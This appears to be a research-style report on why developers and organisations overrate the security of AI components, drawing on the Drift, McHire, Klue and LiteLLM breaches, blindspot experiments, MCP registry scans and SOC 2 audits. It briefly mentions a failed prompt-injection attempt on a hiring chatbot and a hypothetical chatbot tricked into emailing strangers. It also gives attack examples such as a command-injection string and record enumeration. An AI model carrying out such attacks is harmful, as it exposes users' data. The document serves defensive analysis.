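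Cloudflare's account doesn't record what its staff thought about Drift's security beforehand, so the only evidence of their assumptions is how they set up the connection. That setup was safe only if nobody except Drift used the credential or if the support cases held nothing worth stealing, and neither was true. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had done so, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

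The simplest check would have been to list what Drift's credential could read and ask whether a contact chatbot needed that access. Sophos (2025), a security company, also used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to customer data. Whether by caution or luck, Sophos had integrated the same component in a way that exposed less.

Checking where requests came from would also have helped. Clari/Salesloft said all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of IP addresses. The attacker reached Cloudflare from two addresses that Salesloft lists as malicious, so a rule that accepted the credential only from Drift's addresses should have blocked both. Cloudflare now recommends such rules, along with narrower permissions and alerts for unusually large exports.

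### A hiring chatbot with the password 123456

McHire is a recruitment website that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with Olivia, a chatbot from the company Paradox.ai. In *Would you like an IDOR with that* (2025), the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe spending a few hours on the site.

They first tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed to be limited to prepared replies. Then they noticed a small sign-in link for Paradox staff. They entered "123456" as both the username and the password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant.

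From there they could see that the site fetched each applicant's conversation by number. Their own test application's number was about 64 million. When they lowered it, the site returned another applicant's name and contact details, because the software did not check whether the person requesting a record was allowed to see it.

Carroll and Curry say the flaw exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. But in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox says that most of the chat records contained no personal information, that the researchers viewed the details of five candidates, and that no other outsider had used the account.

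McHire comes closer than Drift to showing a mistaken belief. On its security page, Paradox told visitors, in Carroll and Curry's paraphrase, that they didn't have to worry about security. That is marketing, and the company's engineers may have known better. But Paradox had also commissioned or run penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system), and none had revealed the flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) describes these tests as annual, so the testers probably had several chances to find it. Passing repeated tests would have given Paradox some reason to believe, wrongly, that its system was safe.

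Anyone who created two test restaurants, logged in as one and asked for the other's applicants would have found the record flaw. A list of accounts with last login dates would have revealed the test account, which nobody had used since 2019. Paradox says it should have shut the account down. Because the account had been idle for about six years by 2025, its weak password points more to neglect than to a hurried integration.

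### Klue, ten months after Drift

The closest parallel to Drift in 2026 is a breach at Klue, a market-intelligence company whose service connects to its clients' sales systems. Klue's service is less clearly an AI component than Drift, but it connects the same way. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June and later confirmed that an intruder had broken into the systems that run its integrations. The intruder again used OAuth tokens to reach clients' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the breach had affected them.

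A later breach involved AI more directly, but its damage is less certain. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, warned 1.4% of its users that intruders might have obtained their keys for model providers. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who steal similar credentials, AI access tokens, to run models on someone else's account.

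Nobody had to trick a model to get the data at Drift, McHire or Klue, but successful prompt injections may be harder to notice. Investigators can follow the logins and exports made with a stolen token, as Cloudflare did, while a malicious sentence in a chat can look like any other message.

Klue's clients are a difficult case for any theory of why companies trust these connections. Several of them sell security, and the thefts through Drift had been widely reported less than a year earlier, so at least some of them had probably thought of the risk. Some may have believed that Klue protected its tokens better than Salesloft had. Others may have accepted the risk because they didn't consider their sales records sensitive enough to justify giving up a useful service.

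## Why does a component that works feel secure to the developer?

Developers usually find out within minutes whether a component works, but they may never find out whether it is secure. Most psychological explanations of overestimated security build on this difference. Researchers have tested some of them on programmers, though almost always with ordinary code. The most careful experiments concern API blindspots, which are API calls that developers misunderstand.

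### A date function that can switch off the server

In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) gave six short programming puzzles to each of 109 Java developers, 70 of them professionals and the rest students. Four of each person's puzzles contained a call that often misleads developers, and two contained only harmless calls. The researchers told participants that the study was about how developers reason about code and did not mention security.

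One puzzle showed a function called setDate, which changes the date on a Windows server. It takes the new date as text, adds the text to the system's DATE command and runs the result. Passing in "10-12-2015" changes the date, but passing in "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s" also shuts down the server, because "&&" joins two commands and the function never checks that the text is a date. Participants had to choose which of five statements would be true if the function received arbitrary text. The right answer was that it might do more than change the date.

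This code compiles, runs and gives the right result for every real date, so a developer who tried it out would see nothing wrong.

Blindspots cut the odds of a correct answer to 0.44 times the odds for puzzles without one (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.63), but developers felt about as sure of their answers. After each puzzle, they rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that they had solved it correctly, and these ratings were only 0.11 points lower for puzzles with a blindspot (interval from 0.36 lower to 0.15 higher).

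The Java developers solved 46% of the puzzles without a blindspot and 29% of those with one. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so they were 46/54, or 0.85, without a blindspot and 29/71, or 0.41, with one. Dividing 0.41 by 0.85 gives an odds ratio of 0.48. The published 0.44 is slightly lower because it comes from a statistical model that also allows for some people being better at puzzles than others. The developers' success rate with a blindspot was 63% of their rate without one (29/46), not 44%, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than success rates.

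The puzzles were hard even without a blindspot, and someone guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. The Java result came mainly from calls that read and write files and other data. On puzzles about encryption or handling text, a group that includes setDate, developers did about equally well with and without a blindspot. But that comparison is weak, because only three of the puzzles without a blindspot were of these kinds.

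### The same experiment in Python

Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 129 new developers and 22 new puzzles, this time in Python (*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, 2023). The effect was larger, with developers solving 74% of the puzzles without a blindspot and 36% of those with one (odds ratio 0.17). Blindspots hurt performance on all three kinds of puzzle.

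One of the Python puzzles used the function "input". Its name suggests that it reads what the user types, but in older versions of Python it also runs the text as code. Of all the puzzles, this one is probably the most similar to prompt injection.

Neither the Java study nor the Python study found that experience helped. The Java result is inconclusive, because the estimated effect of years of programming was compatible with anything from a large harm to a large benefit. The Python study is more convincing evidence that experience made no difference, because its statistical analysis favoured that explanation over the data being too thin to show an effect.

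The finding about confidence is less settled. The analysis of the Python data alone favoured no difference in confidence between the two kinds of puzzle, but the result was inconclusive when Brun and colleagues combined the languages. The ratings suggest that developers get little warning of a blindspot, but they don't directly measure overestimated security, because participants rated their confidence that their answers were correct, not that the code was secure.

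The design doesn't show why blindspots mislead people either. Brun and colleagues suggest that developers may overlook the dangerous behaviour, or may know about it and find the code harder to follow as a result. The first explanation seems better, because developers didn't rate those puzzles as harder, as they should have if they knew about the behaviour and were struggling with it.

In Python, blindspots had the worst effect in the simplest code, perhaps because people take less care when code looks easy. If so, the same could happen with AI components, since calling a model API takes only a few lines. But this is a guess, because in Java the effect was worst in the most complex code. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with a model API or an MCP server.

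### Security goes unnoticed until someone mentions it

*It's the Psychology Stupid* (Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2014) proposes that developers overlook vulnerabilities because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They therefore rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that leave out some of the available information. Programmers focus on making the code do its job, so their shortcuts leave out vulnerabilities, which tend to involve unusual inputs.

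To test this, the researchers gave 47 people, most of them professional developers, six pieces of code that each contained a security flaw. For the first two, they asked what the code did and how to modify it. For the next two, they also asked whether the code could produce unexpected results. For the last two, they told participants that there was a security flaw and asked them to find it. Graders scored the answers from 0 (completely wrong) to 2 (identified the flaw).

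The question about unexpected results didn't mention security, but it nearly tripled the average score, from 0.31 with no hint to 0.90. Participants who knew there was a flaw averaged 1.10.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a reminder. Everyone got the hints in the same order, so participants may have become more suspicious as they went along. Nobody asked them to look for a problem in the first two pieces of code, so some may have seen one and not mentioned it. The published statistics also imply that the comparison used only about 20 of the 47 people.

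From what they said afterwards, 25 of the 47 participants (53%) knew about a type of vulnerability but did not connect it with the code in front of them. When given the chance to fix a flaw of a type they knew, 17 left it in. One participant said that developers are used to thinking of users as foolish, but "we do not tend to think of the user as evil".

Developers may need reminders about security during the task itself. The engineers whom Bappy and colleagues watched had discussed security minutes earlier, yet they left it out of their first prompts to the AI assistant. This fits the advice in the 2014 study that programming tools should remind developers about security while they write the relevant code. Neither study involved connecting an AI component, but that task also has an obvious functional goal that can absorb a developer's attention.

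### Why a successful demonstration is poor evidence

On Friday, the retailer's staff tested their support chatbot by asking about parcels, and they got correct answers by email. This result is evidence that the chatbot is secure only if a secure chatbot was more likely to produce it than an insecure one. A chatbot that can email anybody would have passed the test just as well as one that can email only the customer in the chat, so the test gave the retailer no evidence about which of the two it had.

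More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose the staff sent 300 typical questions and nothing went wrong. If 1% of typical questions caused a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The staff could be fairly sure that the failure rate was below 1%, but only for typical questions. An attacker doesn't pick questions at random. If one message in a million makes the chatbot email a stranger, an attacker who finds that message can send it repeatedly, even though ordinary customers will almost never send it.

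Developers can make the same mistake when they test security itself. *I Don't Know Too Much About It* (Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) recounts a case from earlier research in which a developer checked an encrypted connection with Wireshark, a program that displays network traffic. The data looked garbled, so the developer concluded that the connection was secure. But the developer's program did not validate certificates, so it could have been sending encrypted data to an impostor, and the traffic would have looked just as garbled.

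Many developers judge AI output by whether it works. For *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development*, Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 professionals in 2023 who were early adopters of AI for programming. Ten checked AI-written code by looking at its output, usually after reading the code.

The closest evidence on AI components is *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people who build pre-trained models into software and a survey of 86 more. One interviewee described picking a few questions at random and checking that the model gave safe answers. In the survey, 87% said it was very or extremely important to address malicious use. Yet 27% gave testing a low priority when the concern was misuse, compared with 16% when it was the model's own behaviour,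 such as biased or unreliable output. "Misuse" included careless use by customers as well as attacks, so the 27% is only a rough measure of attitudes to security testing.

A component can pass a functional test and still be insecure, and these studies show that developers rely on such tests. But none of the studies measured developers' confidence in a component's security before and after they saw it work. A good demonstration plausibly makes developers feel safer, but this is still a conjecture.

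### Trust in the supplier's expertise

It is reasonable for developers to place some trust in suppliers. A company that trains language models knows far more about them than an online retailer does, and a developer who re-examined every component would never finish a product. The mistake is to extend that trust to things the supplier doesn't control. A model provider may have worked hard to make its model resist prompt injection, but it can't know that the retailer's email tool will send messages to any address.

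In the 2014 study by Oliveira and colleagues, 14 of the 47 participants brought up trust in APIs when explaining why developers miss flaws. One said people normally expect an official library not to have this kind of vulnerability. Oliveira and colleagues add that trust also protects developers from blame, because they can say they were only using a well-known component.

Tahaei and colleagues found similar attitudes when they interviewed 20 computer science students. One said that because Android restricted how he could develop an app, it should provide security he could rely on. Others thought security was the responsibility of a separate team or the whole company.

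Some direct evidence about AI components comes from Gao and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people. Half of them trusted the companies that supplied their models, data or services to have taken precautions against failures. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". That remark is about ethics, and the interviews covered failures of all kinds, so the interviews don't show how many developers would say the same about security. They also don't show that the trust was misplaced, because nobody tested the products.

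### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A review of software that advises doctors found that wrong advice led to errors of commission, and that these errors depended partly on how much effort checking the advice took.

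Participants in the experiments with rigged coding assistants made what look like errors of commission. Nearly all of Park's students handed in the insecure code their assistant suggested, and about a third of the freelancers in the password study accepted weak code even after a warning. But these results don't prove that automation was the reason. To show that it was, researchers would have to give some participants the same bad suggestion from a colleague or a website and see whether fewer of them accepted it.

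The effort of checking probably matters for programmers too. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) points out that developers use AI to save time, so expecting them to spend that time on security checks is paradoxical. Bappy and colleagues found that engineers trusted AI about as much for security-critical code as for routine code. One engineer said AI had made him lazy and that he no longer read code line by line.

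*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that automation bias can grow as developers hand over more work, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on how long-term use affects experienced engineers' ability to check code for security.

All this concerns AI that helps write software. With an AI component, a developer might make an error of omission by assuming there has been no attack when a filter for malicious prompts raises no alarm. This is an argument by analogy, and no experiment seems to have tested it.

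### Optimism and the absence of attacks

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to similar people. Some of the students Tahaei and colleagues interviewed seemed to have this bias. One said, "We are just average people," and thought small security measures were enough. Another called herself a boring computer user who did nothing that would expose her to a virus.

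These remarks are weak evidence of a bias. The students were talking about their own security rather than a product's, and a boring user may be at lower risk than a bank. To detect the bias, researchers would have to ask many developers to compare their risk with that of similar developers. If nearly all said theirs was below average, many would have to be wrong.

Developers who seem optimistic about security may be judging the stakes reasonably. Tabarsi and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals, and 13 considered AI-written code secure enough for their purposes, mainly because they didn't use it in live products or critical systems. If they were right about how they used the code, they were closer to accepting a risk than to overestimating security. Their judgement could become a mistake later if an experiment turned into a product and nobody reconsidered whether the code was secure enough.

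Developers may also feel secure because they have seen no successful attack. One of Tahaei's students ran a server at home and could see automated programs constantly trying to log in. He found this a little scary, but thought his password had been strong enough to keep them out. He had some evidence for this, since the password had apparently survived many guesses, but those attempts tested only the login's resistance to guessing.

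The developer may not see failed attacks on an AI component. A quiet month could mean that nobody attacked, that every attack failed, or that one succeeded without anyone noticing. Cloudflare learned of the theft through Drift only when its suppliers reported it, six days after the attacker copied the data. No study appears to have measured how much a quiet period raises developers' confidence in an AI component.

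### Are developers biased, or do they lack feedback?

Developers may have sound judgement but too little information to judge security well. People learn to estimate accurately by finding out how their earlier estimates turned out. Programmers constantly get this feedback about whether code works, because broken code produces errors and complaints, but insecure code can run for years without producing either.

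This would explain why experience didn't help with blindspots. Someone who has programmed for twenty years may have had thousands of lessons in making code work and only a handful in how attackers break it. But Brun and colleagues suggest that experience might make people overconfident, which could also keep the most experienced developers from doing better than beginners. The result therefore doesn't rule out bias.

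The 2014 study provides clearer evidence that knowledge matters. Participants who knew more of the vulnerabilities scored higher (correlation 0.4). They did best on SQL injection, with an average score of 1.27, and worst on a flaw in how a Python program checked certificates, with 0.37. Even when they knew there was a flaw to find, they averaged only 1.10 out of 2, which suggests that a reminder doesn't help people who don't know what to look for.

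People who build models into products also complain of a lack of feedback. One told Gao and colleagues, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," and 85% of those surveyed agreed that the lack of benchmarks and evaluation methods was a problem.

But a lack of knowledge can't explain everything. In the 2014 study, 25 participants knew about a vulnerability but failed to connect it with the code in front of them. It is less clear why some of the freelancers accepted weak code after a warning. They may have trusted the assistant too much, or the warning may have been too general for them to see what was wrong with that particular code.

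An advocate of the bias account could also object that missing information should make developers wrong in both directions, so that some think secure code is insecure. In Mousavi's encryption task, though, most developers thought their insecure code was secure, and very few thought it was insecure. The objection is good but not decisive, because developers see the program working, so most of the feedback they get is positive. Even an unbiased developer could become too confident by taking that feedback as evidence of security.

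Bappy and colleagues blame the design of AI coding assistants, which they say present programming as getting something to work and leave security until later. They reject ignorance and carelessness as the main cause. Their explanation fits the evidence on attention, but they had no comparison group using a differently designed tool.

Of these explanations, inattention has the best experimental support, and a lack of feedback and knowledge also fits much of the evidence. The case for automation bias or optimism about one's own risk is much weaker, at least for AI components.

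An experiment could help separate bias from missing feedback. Researchers could ask developers to predict how often an attack would succeed against a component they had just integrated, then run the attack and tell them the result. They would repeat this with several more components. If the developers' predictions became accurate, the main problem was probably a lack of feedback. If the predictions stayed too optimistic despite this feedback, bias would be the better explanation.

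## Why do popularity, a known brand and certificates give false assurance?

A developer who can't judge a component's security directly has to go by things that are easier to see, such as how many people use it, who makes it and which audits the maker has passed.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives a numerical example. Suppose there are 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

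Anderson thinks this is one reason why bad security products drive out good ones. If two companies sell support chatbots that look identical, but one costs 20% more because its maker spent money on security, a buyer who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper one. The careful company therefore gains little from its spending. Anderson also points out that the first company to enter some software markets has an advantage, which makes it rational to ship early and fix the product later.

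Akerlof's argument assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security know as little as buyers do, and calls the result a market for silver bullets, an idea set out in the essay *The Market for Silver Bullets*. The objection seems right for many AI components. Most of the developers in Mousavi's experiment believed their insecure code was secure, so if they had been selling it, they would have misled their customers without knowing it. Many MCP servers are also free, so they have no price to fall. Even so, sellers still have little incentive to provide security that nobody can measure, because they gain little from it.

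### What are a thousand stars worth?

Many people treat the number of stars a project has on GitHub as a sign of quality. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Same Name, Different Server*, using the official public registry of MCP servers. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan could scan the source code of 14,353. The scanner looked for patterns typical of eight kinds of weakness and made at least one serious finding in 1,599 servers (11.1%). Most of these findings concerned settings that expose a server to the network without a login.

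After checking a sample by hand, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the servers really had a serious weakness, so roughly a third of the flagged servers were false alarms. Kraishan warns against comparing scanners whose false alarms nobody has measured, so the 7.6% can't be compared directly with Kumar's 86%.

The number of stars was almost unrelated to the number of findings. The rank correlation between them was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

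Kraishan then used a statistical model to compare servers of similar size and age. In this model, the odds of a serious finding were 22% lower for each 2.7-fold increase, approximately, in the star count plus one. A server with 1,000 stars had roughly a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none. The 2.7 comes from the natural logarithm. The paper doesn't say which logarithm it uses, but only the natural one fits the 1,000-star figure: the natural logarithm of 1,001 is 6.9, and 0.78^6.9 is 0.18, while base 10 would give 0.78³, or 0.47.

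Suppose a developer is choosing between a server with no stars and one with 1,000, and the first has an 11% chance of a serious finding. Its odds are 0.11/0.89, or 0.124. Multiplying by 0.18 gives the second server odds of 0.022, or a chance of about 2%. This calculation is incomplete, but taken alone it would make stars an excellent guide.

But popular servers also tend to be larger, and the odds of a serious finding nearly double (1.94 times) each time the number of files grows about 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit). If the popular server has four times as many files, its chance of a serious finding rises from 2% to about 5%. Older servers also had more findings, so if it is four times as old as well, the chance is about 8%.

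The fourfold differences are invented, but the 8% is close to Kraishan's unadjusted result, in which 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a serious finding. The developer needs the unadjusted figure because installing a popular server means installing all its extra code. The developer might reasonably lower their estimate from 11% to 7 or 8% after seeing a thousand stars, but that is no reason to skip checking the login.

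Kraishan found that serious findings were most common (18.6%) in the second-least popular tenth of servers, and suggests that these servers may be visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. This explanation is unlikely, because about half of all the servers had no stars, so those in the second-least popular tenth should be no more visible than those in the least popular tenth.

### A server can change after the review

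Even a careful review covers only the version the reviewer saw. In the registry, 8,900 servers had more than one published version, and 51% of these had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. Kraishan found that 41% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, which the paper calls silent drift.

The most worrying cases were 370 servers (4.2%) whose web address moved to a different host while their name in the registry stayed the same. Suppose the retailer's developer reviews a parcel-tracking server in March and connects the chatbot to it. In April the server's owner moves it to another company's machines. The name is the same and the protocol gives no notice, but the review no longer describes the system that receives the customers' data. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor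 the chatbot could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The 41% counts any rewritten description, even a corrected typo, so it is less alarming than it sounds. But the registry doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so a server could change what its tools do without adding to the figure.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed, but this follows only if the user installed the server on the day it was released. Developers often correct a new release within hours, and a server may change less after that.

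Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). For example, if 8% of the other servers had one, about 20% of the drifting servers would. This association doesn't show that drift makes servers insecure. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that disorganised development leads to both. Web addresses may also contribute, because servers with one have one more thing that can change and had serious findings somewhat more often than servers without one. Drift is a reason to look at a server more closely, but keeping the server's description fixed would not fix a flaw such as a missing login.

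### Well-known suppliers

Akerlof suggested brand names as one remedy for the lemons problem, since a company with a valuable name has more to lose from selling bad goods. This gives developers some reason to prefer an established model provider to an unknown one. The remedy works less well for security than for cars, because customers may never learn that a supplier was careless.

Buyers may also choose a famous supplier for reasons that have little to do with quality. According to Anderson, managers often buy products they know to be defective from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. A long customer list may therefore show only that many managers chose the supplier to protect their jobs.

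Paradox.ai, which supplied the McDonald's hiring chatbot, had many Fortune 500 customers. Krebs on Security reports that malware on a Paradox developer's device stole hundreds of passwords in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large companies, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger login system since 2020, but the malware also stole the developer's credentials for that system. Another company that saw Lockheed Martin on Paradox's website might have assumed that the defence contractor had checked Paradox's password security.

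This is one case, and nobody appears to have compared the security of AI components from well-known and obscure suppliers. A known brand may still be a useful signal on average.

### A seal more common on untrustworthy sites

The best data on certificates come from ordinary websites rather than AI components. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied about half a million popular sites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. He judged each site's trustworthiness using automatic tests by SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

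Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites that seek a certificate are worse than the rest. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, so a dubious site could get a seal with little trouble and use it to reassure visitors. Sites also paid TRUSTe for certification, so it had little reason to turn them away.

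A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, and the retailer's Friday test did not meet it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, so seeing it was a reason to trust a site slightly less.

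TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and the seal still uninformative, because if enough applicants are bad, those left after rejecting 12% can still be worse than average. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules concerned the use of personal data, while SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware. But visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably didn't make that distinction.

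Only 3 of 287 sites (1%) with a seal from a stricter scheme, BBBOnLine, failed the tests. Edelman takes this as a sign that careful vetting works, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. When he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the BBBOnLine seal was negative, though this could also be chance. His study provides much better evidence that a lax seal can mislead than that a strict one helps.

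### What does a SOC 2 audit test?

AI suppliers often advertise a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the controls, or procedures and safeguards, that a company uses to protect its systems and data. The report always covers security and can also cover areas such as privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also assesses whether they worked over a period of months, for example by checking that the company closed the accounts of a sample of employees who left. Suppliers may also have an ISO 27001 certificate, which means an auditor has confirmed that the way they manage information security meets an international standard.

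These audits can provide evidence about how a supplier protects its customers' tokens, the protection that failed at Salesloft Drift. They don't require the auditor to attack the product, and they don't measure how often a model follows malicious instructions. They also can't cover the customer's side of the integration, such as the retailer's email tool.

### Two certified suppliers

LiteLLM is a software package that lets a program call more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and TechInformed reports almost 3.5 million downloads in one day at the end of March 2026. A week earlier, attackers had published two versions of the package that stole passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them.

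LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy, so the process picked up one that attackers had tampered with. The scanner ran in an environment that held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing passwords, which the attackers used to publish their own versions of the package.

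According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), developers who had specified an earlier version were safe, while those who requested "litellm" without a version number during the attack could get the malicious code. PyPI, the site that distributes the package, blocked the two malicious versions after about 40 minutes. Popularity may have helped, since more users means more people who might notice a problem, but luck also helped, because a bug in the malware caused a crash that revealed it.

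The certificates themselves may have been unsound. TechCrunch reported that the startup Delve had handled LiteLLM's certification. Corporate Compliance Insights describes an investigation by anonymous former customers, who allege that Delve fabricated audit reports and that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve denies issuing fake reports and says independent auditors write the final ones. The allegations don't establish that LiteLLM's report was false.

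A genuine audit could have missed the problem too. SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing suppliers, but an auditor could find LiteLLM's general procedures adequate without noticing that one scanner updated automatically. LiteLLM has since announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report.

Paradox also had certificates, having announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, yet the test account with the password "123456" stayed open until 2025. In *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* (Communications of the ACM), a security architect says these standards describe the processes that were missing, such as regular reviews to disable unused accounts. Paradox told Krebs that at the time of the audit it did not hold its contractors to the same standards as its own staff. The account also dates from 2019, so it may not have existed during the months the auditors examined.

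### When does a certificate carry information?

Edelman's condition applies to honest audits too, so a certificate becomes less informative as more insecure suppliers obtain one. Suppose half of all AI suppliers have good security, and customers demand SOC 2 reports, so 90% of the good suppliers and 80% of the others have one. A buyer who sees a report should raise their estimate that the supplier is good from 50% to only 53% (0.45 divided by 0.45 + 0.40). A missing report would be more informative, because it would lower the estimate to 33%. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

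It also matters who chooses the auditor. Anderson contrasts the US government's old Orange Book scheme, in which the government evaluated products it would rely on, with later schemes in which the vendor hired the evaluator. Vendors could look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. SOC 2 has the same weakness, because the supplier picks and pays the auditor. However, auditors who approve anything risk their licence and reputation.

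A full SOC 2 report is more useful than the badge on a supplier's website, because it names the systems and dates covered and, for Type 2, lists the auditor's tests and any failures. The retailer could check whether the report covers the system that stores customers' OAuth tokens, and ask whether the supplier's contractors have to follow the same rules as staff. In 2019, Paradox did not require this of its contractors.

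## Why do organisations fail to catch the mistake?

A developer's mistaken belief does little harm if a colleague corrects it before release. Most sizeable companies employ people who could, such as managers, buyers, lawyers, security reviewers and the staff who run the finished product.

Suppose the online retailer were large enough to have all of these, and on Wednesday the chatbot's developer began to wonder whether the email tool should accept any address. The doubt would be justified and would take an afternoon to resolve, but it could get lost at several points before or after the chatbot reaches customers.

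### How a doubt gets lost

The manager has promised the chatbot by Friday, and the plan leaves no time to look into doubts, so the developer makes a note to return to them after launch. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), 27 AI engineers described how they saw their responsibility for harm. One said, "I don't have time allocated during my normal week to think about" responsible AI, a term that covers harms such as bias as well as security. Programmers can skip security work even when they know it matters. In *Am I Responsible for End-User's Security?* (Wijayarathna and Arachchilage, 2018), 40 programmers worked on a security task, such as adding a Google login to a website. They said testing was important, but most did none, because it took time and they lacked the knowledge.

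Buyers could also raise the question when they purchase a component, but they tend to ask about other things. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 meeting where ten practitioners from eight companies met researchers to discuss the security of third-party software. The practitioners found it hard to choose AI models and providers they could trust. Their teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks, and the decision also depended on where the data would be stored and whether the lawyers approved. A lawyer can approve the retailer's contract with a model provider without learning about the email tool.

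Buyers have even less information about small suppliers. In *Niche AI tools pose major cybersecurity risk to infrastructure operators*, Geller (2026) reports a warning from the security firm TrendAI that companies' vetting processes weren't designed for obscure AI services. TrendAI has a commercial interest in such warnings, but this one is plausible.

The security team might not see the chatbot. At the summit, practitioners said that developers choose most components and that security teams step in only when a scanner raises a concern, often after the component is already in use. These scanners mostly compare a product's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities. The retailer's developer wrote the email tool, so it isn't on those lists and doesn't trigger an alert.

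When one team hands the chatbot to another, the second team gets working software and a setup guide, but the note about email addresses stays on the developer's task list. An engineer in Widder and Nafus's study had to state in a privacy questionnaire how his team's data storage was secured. He said an engineering team doesn't know this, because it depends on IT support. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of problem structural secrecy. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the division of labour can keep safety information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

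If a retailer reviews security only for new products, nobody checks the AI component again after launch, even when the provider updates the model or the retailer adds a tool that issues refunds.

The retailer is invented, and nobody appears to have followed a real AI feature through all these stages. The summit report summarises a conversation among ten people and doesn't say how many held each view. It also describes organisations that would have caught some mistakes, because they blocked or tightly limited MCP connections to internal systems by default. A developer there would probably have to ask before making one.

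### Everyone relies on someone else

The retailer's developer assumes that the model provider has dealt with malicious prompts. The provider assumes that its customers limit what their tools can do. The manager assumes that the security team would have objected to anything dangerous, and the security team assumes that a scanner would have raised an alert. Each has some reason for its assumption, but as a result nobody checks the email tool.

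Multiple approvals can make managers very confident. Three independent checks that each catch 80% of flaws would together miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each checker does less because the other two exist, the share missed could be far higher. A manager who sees three approvals on a form can't tell whether the checkers relied on each other.

Most of the 40 programmers in Wijayarathna and Arachchilage's study did not think security was somebody else's job. After completing a task with a security API, they said whether their users' security depended on how they had done the work, on the API, or on both.

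| Security depends on | Programmers |
|---|---|
| Only my implementation | 6 |
| My implementation and the API | 24 |
| Only the API | 10 |

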